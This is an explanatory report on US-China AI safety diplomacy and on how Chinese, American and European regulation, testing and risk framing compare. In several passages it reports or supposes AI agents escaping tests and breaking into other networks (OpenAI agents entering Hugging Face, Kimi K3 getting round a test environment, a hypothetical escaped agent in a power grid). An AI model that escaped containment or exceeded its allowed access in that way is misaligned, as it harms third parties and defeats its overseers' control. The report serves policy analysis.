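Chinese and American officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This narrow commitment was probably easy to make, since neither government was known to want AI to make that decision.

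The talks resumed under Donald Trump. He and Xi agreed on a new round at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably learn the same about the United States.

The next round took place in September, alongside trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired the round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Both men also handle trade, which gives the AI talks senior attention but makes it easier to bargain over safety along with tariffs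 and chips.

At a Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the two governments' accounts, which match closely except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" throughout and said the leaders had agreed on that term, while the Chinese foreign ministry kept to "AI". The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing approved of the arrangement.

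A channel between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and enter a Chinese power company's network. Chinese engineers would see an attack from the United States and could not tell whether anyone had ordered it. A quick message from Washington might defuse the situation if Washington knew what had happened and Beijing believed the message.

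VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes what such a channel would require. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and employ technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

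In November the two governments talked about safety and fought over chips in the same fortnight:

- On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before release.
- On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, so that Chinese companies could not simply rent abroad what they were unable to buy. Two Chinese ministries objected.
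- On 19 November, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).
- On 20 November, Bessent said that the presidents had also reached an understanding on military AI.

In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the two leaders agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved". That is much broader than the nuclear promise of 2024, but also looser, because an officer who approves whatever the computer recommends is still "involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump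 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. Abiri (2026), in an essay for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would go further than exchanging methods because it would lead to duties for companies. Trump is unlikely to accept duties set by an international body. He said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and the foreign ministry's idea of a UN institution would probably count as such regulation.

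### Beijing and the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 the heads of three American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, spoke in favour of moderating the pace of frontier AI. Beijing's response was hostile, even though some of the warnings from American researchers resembled those Yao and Zeng had been giving in China for years.

Global Times, a Party newspaper, called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Channel NewsAsia. A China Daily editorial on 14 September described the three men's statements as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared their plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. The same day, Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

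The charge of protecting American dominance is a little odd, because if only the American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would catch up. A slowdown would hurt China if it applied to Chinese developers too, or if Washington tightened its chip controls to keep them from catching up in the meantime. Global Times seems to have expected that, since it accused Anthropic of wanting "technological barriers" against China. The November chip rules suggest that the fear had some basis, although Washington had its own reasons for them and had not agreed to any slowdown.

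Global Times also argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI, because the world would have to learn more by trial and error. The argument is plausible for safety research, where one laboratory's discovery can protect everyone. It is much weaker for chips, which Chinese companies could just as easily use to build more powerful models.

The state security minister, Chen Yixin, had published his warning about American models the day before Guo spoke. He named OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos and called for stronger AI security. Yet Beijing did not welcome a plan to slow down the models' successors. The simplest explanation is that it dislikes the models but fears a slowdown on American terms more, and would rather improve its own defences.

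Beijing still acknowledged the danger. One day after complaining of fearmongering, Guo called for prompt safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them. China has also accepted product delays. In 2023, its companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, though in that case the Chinese government decided how long the delay would last.

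### A position in a contest, or a shared danger?

Sceptics think that safety language mainly serves China's position in a technology contest. A country that is behind benefits from rules that spread technology and loses from rules that preserve the current order, and China's proposals fit that pattern. The initiative describes chip controls as an obstacle to good governance. China prefers to negotiate at the United Nations, where each country has one vote and many governments are friendly to it. Its diplomats leave out enforcement, so China gives up nothing by endorsing the principles. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, notes that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which gives it little reason to accept limits now.

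The opposite view is that shared danger gives China a real interest in rules. An escaped agent can enter a Chinese hospital's network as easily as an American one, and a Chinese company may be the one that loses control of it. MIRI says that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage since at least 2017, and its collection of statements includes Xi's call in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". Sceptics would point out that such statements are easy to make. China's domestic regulation is better evidence. Regulators have imposed tests, ethics reviews and delays on Chinese companies and have begun work on a mandatory standard for agents, which would not be necessary just to gain a rhetorical advantage over Washington.

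The two views are compatible, since a government can fear the risks of AI and still compete over who manages them. Bessent similarly links safety to national advantage when he says that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The disagreement matters when safety and advantage conflict, and in those cases China's conduct would be more informative than its speeches.

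The most telling sign that Beijing cares about more than competing with Washington would be if it reported an accident of its own. If a Chinese model escaped and Beijing told Washington within hours, it would be admitting a weakness to a rival in order to limit the damage. A government that cared only about competing would use the channel to ask about American accidents and keep quiet about Chinese ones. Outsiders could see an earlier sign if China required its companies to report such incidents to regulators, which Triolo says it would have to do.

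The definitions China is willing to accept are another test. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that China and the United States agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control. It also proposed deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. These proposals are more exact than anything in the initiative. If Chinese negotiators accepted a definition that covered China's own open models, developers such as Moonshot AI might have to prove much more before publishing one. If they insisted on a definition that only American systems met, the sceptics would have a strong case.

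It is unclear whether China keeps safety talks going when it is losing the argument over chips. The meeting in Shenzhen is mildly encouraging, because Xi asked for cooperation on AI risks three days after the new American restrictions. But he also wanted tariff cuts and a longer trade truce, which gave him other reasons to be conciliatory. The evidence would be clearer if China sought cooperation at a summit where it had nothing else to gain, or offered to share test results whether or not it could buy chips.

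More workshops, initiatives and promises of human control would do little to show which view is right, since both views predict them. Incident reports would be much stronger evidence, but the two governments may well keep them secret. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect the sensitive information that passes through it. If they can, outsiders might be unable to tell whether China had used the channel honestly.

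## Comparison with Western safety discourse

Western views on AI safety always varied. In 2023, American and European scientists, campaigners and governments disagreed about which dangers were real, and some wanted rules much like those China already had.

### What Westerners asked for in 2023

The best-known demand came from the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March that asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wrote that companies were racing to build minds that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". The institute's website lists 31,810 signatures. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that the signatories were not asking for a ban on AI research or on products already for sale. Fortune (2023)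 reported that they also wanted liability for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research and new regulators.

The laboratories carried on, but in September 2026 the heads of three American AI companies spoke in favour of a milder version of the idea, moderating the pace of development. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026 one of those companies, Anthropic, had dropped its own promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

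On 30 May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety published it in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Decoder's *Existential risk* notes that Chinese scientists also signed. The statement doesn't specify a cause or remedy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. The Korea Times reports that by 2026 Anthropic had warned investors of "existential" dangers in its prospectus.

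Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of language models in 2021, criticized the pause letter within days. They said that AI companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data and spreading synthetic media, and that talk of hypothetical future minds distracted people from these harms. They wanted companies to label synthetic media and disclose their training data.

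When the open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems was published in March 2023, China already required labels on synthetic media. Four months later, it issued rules requiring companies to explain their training data to inspectors. On these points, the Chinese rules were closer than the letter to what Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had called for. However, Gebru and Bender wanted companies to be accountable to the public, while companies in China are accountable to the state.

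President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. According to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025), it required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data were biological sequences such as DNA. Other provisions dealt with bias in decisions about people. Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and his administration avoids the word "safety". The paper quotes Vice-President JD Vance as saying that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

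American states have since filled part of the gap. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Both laws address catastrophic risks, so they do little for people who were more concerned about bias.

The European Union first focused on how AI is used. In its 2021 draft of the AI Act, the European Commission set stricter duties for riskier uses, such as hiring and policing. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for companies that make general-purpose models. The Act became law in 2024. A voluntary code from July 2025 gives makers of the most capable models one way to show that they comply. Zhang and colleagues list the four dangers the code covers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful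 manipulation.

### Five questions

The extinction statement answers only the top question in this table, so it has no column.

| | Chinese rules and frameworks | Pause letter | Biden's order | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong? | Banned content and social disorder; more recently, AI that escapes control | Machines that nobody can understand or control | Help with weapons and cyberattacks; biased decisions | Harmful uses; four catastrophic dangers from the most capable models |
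| What must people keep under control? | The model, its output and its users | The race between laboratories | The largest models, and access to copies of them | High-risk uses and the most capable models |
| How would anyone discover an unforeseen harm? | Tests against listed risks, then monitoring | Independent review before training | Testers attack the model to find its flaws | Repeated tests during development; incident reports |
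| Who checks the developer? | The developer, then regulators before a public launch | Outside experts | The developer, which reports to the government | The developer, under its own safety framework, and EU regulators |
| What happens while the risk is unknown? | Companies launch under provisional rules | Laboratories stop for six months | Companies keep training and notify the government | Developers plan for abilities that no model has yet |

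The governments differ most in what they test and who can stop a developer. Even on the second point, they are closer to one another than any of them is to the people who signed the pause letter.

### Testing what a model says or what it can do

Chinese regulators mostly test what a chatbot says, while American and European officials put more weight on what a model can do. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of CAICT, a research institute linked to China's industry ministry, which tested models on hazardous chemicals but classed the subject as "content security", along with gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order on AI directed officials to ask how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than information already on the internet would.

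Suppose that 5 of 100 beginners can work out how to make a poison using a search engine, and 20 can using a search engine and a chatbot. The chatbot has helped 15 more people work it out. If 19 could have done so with the search engine alone, the chatbot would have helped only one more. A tester who checks only for forbidden answers would fail the chatbot in both cases if it gave them, and pass it in both if it had learned to refuse.

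Many Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download and modify. A refusal from one of these models is also less reassuring, because a user may be able to train it to stop refusing. Testing the model's capabilities would show what it could do for that user once it stopped refusing.

Tests of ability don't solve the problem of unforeseen harm, because testers still have to choose which abilities to look for. But a tester who gives a model a computer and a difficult task may discover behaviour they didn't expect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents unexpectedly left a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI learned about the behaviour through harm to another company.

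Chinese testing has become more like Western testing. In November 2025 CAICT reported on 15 Chinese models that write computer code and judged two to be high risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, one of CAICT's concerns was how often a non-professional could use a model to produce complete attack code, which is similar to the poison example.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had published a more general scheme that July. If a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should add protections and oversight before continuing. If it crosses a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, the developer may have to restrict further work or public release. The scheme is voluntary, and Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only 3 of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results.

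### Who can stop a developer

A Chinese company needs approval before it launches a public chatbot, whereas Western governments have mostly let developers set their own limits and asked them to comply. Developers usually set these limits in a frontier safety policy, which names dangerous abilities and says what the company will do if a model acquires them. Zhang and colleagues trace the general form of these policies to Holden Karnofsky, an American analyst of AI risk, who called such promises "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model has ability X, the company must have safeguard Y in place.

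Agreeing in advance what to do if a model gains a dangerous ability is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty. Someone who thinks a model will never help to make a biological weapon and someone who expects it next year can agree on the response without estimating a probability. The weakness is that somebody has to think of the danger first. The EU code partly addresses this by telling companies to describe at least one level of ability that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they might reach it.

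Companies can also rewrite their own promises, as Anthropic did. The policy director of METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could build up gradually without anyone ever feeling obliged to act. Eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul summit commitments, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a safety policy.

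The newer laws make these promises harder to drop. California can fine a developer up to $1 million, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. Developers also have to report accidents quickly:

- California: within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York: within 72 hours.
- EU code: within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

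TC260's emergency guidance of September 2025 sorts AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, but it isn't binding.

Chinese and Western regulators could learn from each other. Chinese officials can keep a product off the market, which is a stronger power than fining the company. But China's chatbot rules don't cover models that a company keeps for its own use, whereas the EU code calls for tests at several points during development. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require frontier safety policies, which they think would fit the prevention and monitoring phases of China's emergency law. They argue for convergence, so they emphasise what the two systems share.

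Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI companies. Channel NewsAsia reports that China has not proposed this and relies instead on duties placed on developers, state-backed standards and outside testing. An embedded monitor might notice something unusual that a questionnaire did not cover, but one who depends on the company for access may hesitate to antagonize it.

### Carrying on in the meantime

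Neither Beijing nor Washington treats unknown risks as a reason to stop AI development. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither agreed to slow anything down at their September 2026 summit. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same.

The pause letter had Chinese signatories, including Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun. Some scientists in both countries therefore supported a pause, while both governments opposed one. Comparing only "China" with "the West" would obscure this disagreement within each country.

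The spread of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026 illustrates how China continues to deploy AI while responding to its risks. Zhang and colleagues describe how technology companies and local governments quickly adopted it. Central regulators then restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies. China's computer emergency centre warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and delete emails or important production data. Agile governance suits small harms such as deleted emails.

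### What two studies found

Wasil and Durgin searched for Chinese statements using the term for general AI, 通用人工智能, and then other terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized officials and senior academics who might advise them. For the United States, they focused on policymakers and congressional testimony. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or other safety and security threats, and they say they did not try to describe the debate about how likely such risks are.

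Because the collection was compiled by looking for statements of concern, it can show that concern exists, but not how common it is.

Showing that concern exists is still useful because some people deny it. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said in September 2026 that nobody in China talks about AI doom or catastrophe, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site. The several statements Wasil and Durgin had published two years earlier are enough to refute that claim.

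The collection quotes different kinds of people in each country. Of its seven Chinese statements on safety and security, four are from scientists and three are from a single TC260 document, including two about banned content. Members of Congress made three of the five American statements. One member, Don Beyer, said that even a one in 1,000 chance of human extinction was too large to ignore. American politicians may be readier than Chinese officials to talk about extinction, but a hand-picked collection can't establish that.

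Siddiqui and colleagues took a more systematic approach, collecting 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and a few other authors. They left out diplomatic declarations because they wanted to see what each country told its own people, so their findings on China are less likely to reflect safety statements meant mainly for foreigners.

The researchers read each document line by line in its original language and labelled passages by type of risk and method of governance, which gave them 241 Chinese quotations and 189 American ones. Two of them then separately judged how much the countries agreed on each subject and settled their differences by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed and "weak" if most of it did not.

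| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users who can't find out how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outsiders |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; opaque reasoning; dangerous abilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; registration; watermarks; evaluations; deliberate attacks on models to find flaws |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

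The two countries agreed more about risks than about remedies. Even "moderate" agreement could include large differences. For example, both had some form of registration, but the United States based it on the computing power used in training and China on a service's ability to influence the public. The United States, but not China, would have required a company to report a huge model it kept to itself. Only China would have required registration of a small chatbot with a political audience.

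They found that Chinese and American concerns about dangerous AI capabilities overlapped considerably on chemical and biological weapons. They also found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but far more discussion of such models among Americans. They collected their documents five months before TC260 published its first framework, so the Chinese position has changed since.

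The American side has changed even more. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the federal executive, and Biden's order was a prominent source. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that Trump's decision to rescind the order limits what their comparison can show. The sample also included 13 documents from Chinese companies but only three from American ones. The researchers did not calculate how often their coders agreed, so it is hard to know whether another team would have reached the same ratings.

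### The political system

The Party's determination to stay in power explains why Chinese regulators put political content first. Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese policymakers worry about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the "wrong" things about Taiwan, and a mass movement strong enough to topple the Party. Writing about AI in September 2026, state security minister Chen Yixin included threats to Party rule among the risks, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, says Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

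Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society as Americans do. This may be because the state already tells laboratories what is harmful, so they have less reason to investigate the question themselves.

China's political system alone cannot explain the change in how its government frames AI safety. The system was the same in 2017, when the national AI plan hardly mentioned machines that people might be unable to stop, and in 2025, when TC260 made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The United States also reversed its policy without changing its constitution, as Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months. Setting conditions before a product goes on sale is not limited to one-party states either, since the EU AI Act does so too.

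### Distance from the frontier

Eric Xu of Huawei offered another explanation on 17 September 2026, when a journalist asked him about American calls to slow down. According to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, he said American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are. He said they might therefore see risks that Chinese companies cannot, and that Chinese developers might have to move faster until they could feel those risks too. He also said people should balance AI development against its risks.

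Some observers link differences in how Chinese and American developers see AI risk to differences in progress and computing power. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) quotes Qian as saying that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster. Chan believes that limited computing power makes runaway AI self-improvement seem distant to Chinese companies. Some Chinese engineers told the Wall Street Journal much the same about existential threats.

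The progress of Chinese AI models explains the timing of official concern better than China's political system does. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged. She thinks Beijing now takes a more active position because the models are approaching the frontier.

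However, distance from the frontier of AI development does not explain who worried first about advanced AI. Zeng Yi was calling for research on the risks of superintelligence in 2019, before any laboratory had built a chatbot like ChatGPT. Gebru had led a research team at Google, one of the leading AI companies, but she was more worried about present harms. Europe has far fewer leading AI companies than China, yet its code lists loss of control as one of four dangers.

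Chinese researchers say they trail American laboratories by months or more. If the gap is only months, Chinese developers should soon see whatever the Americans are seeing now, and may already have begun to. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, got round a test environment in 2026. A gap that short might explain a brief delay in Chinese concern, but not a lasting difference in what regulators test.

Xu's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise either. Developers can act on dangers they haven't experienced themselves, just as an airline can ground its planes after another company's crash. If Americans have seen dangers that Chinese developers have not, it would be easier to ask for their evidence, and The Korea Times column suggests direct channels between companies and researchers for this purpose. Xu fairly complains that American companies keep a lot to themselves. IT Home reports that he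 contrasted them with Chinese developers, whose progress is easier to see because their models are mostly open source. But building a more dangerous model to feel its dangers is close to the opposite of the "forward-looking prevention" that the State Council asked for in 2017.

Xu also has a commercial interest in faster development. Huawei is the main Chinese supplier of the computing equipment used to train advanced models, and he said the same day that it could not make enough to meet demand.

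Some Americans also treat progress as a precondition for caution. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody could give a clear answer. Xu likewise did not say how dangerous Chinese models would have to become before their makers could stop speeding up.

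### Translation

Some of the apparent difference between Chinese and Western writing comes from translation. Because *anquan* means both safety and security, Siddiqui and colleagues call TC260's 2024 chatbot document "safety requirements", while Wasil and Durgin call it "security requirements". The two translations might give readers quite different ideas of what Chinese regulators were worried about.

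Xu's remark may also have changed in translation. In Reuters' English text, he says that American companies may perceive a type of risk that people in China "cannot". IT Home's summary of the transcript Huawei published uses 更弱 ("weaker"), meaning that people in the Chinese market may feel the risk less strongly. This wording weakens his case for speeding up, because people who feel a risk faintly can still act on it. But IT Home was summarising, so the softer wording may not be Xu's own.

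Different vocabulary can also hide a similarity. The Korea Times column cites Qian's argument that many Westerners underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use other terms for it. An American analyst who searched Chinese papers for a literal translation of "recursive self-improvement" might wrongly conclude that nobody was working on it.

Chinese and Western discussions of AI safety can use the word "control" to mean different things. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in the DigiChina forum that in Chinese AI policy it may refer to politics, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks Xi's explicit mention of "loss of control" over AI in July 2026 was new, but finds it unclear whether he meant what foreign safety researchers mean. An essay published in the Party's main theoretical journal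 the day before Xi's remark suggested a broader meaning, in which people also keep their own judgment and power as they come to rely on machines. In that sense, a chatbot that always obeyed could still threaten human control if people stopped thinking for themselves.

Translation doesn't explain every difference between Chinese and Western safety discourse. TC260 sets a pass mark for refusing forbidden questions but none for whether a model can copy itself. Siddiqui and colleagues read the documents in the original and still found that Chinese and American evaluations tested for different things.
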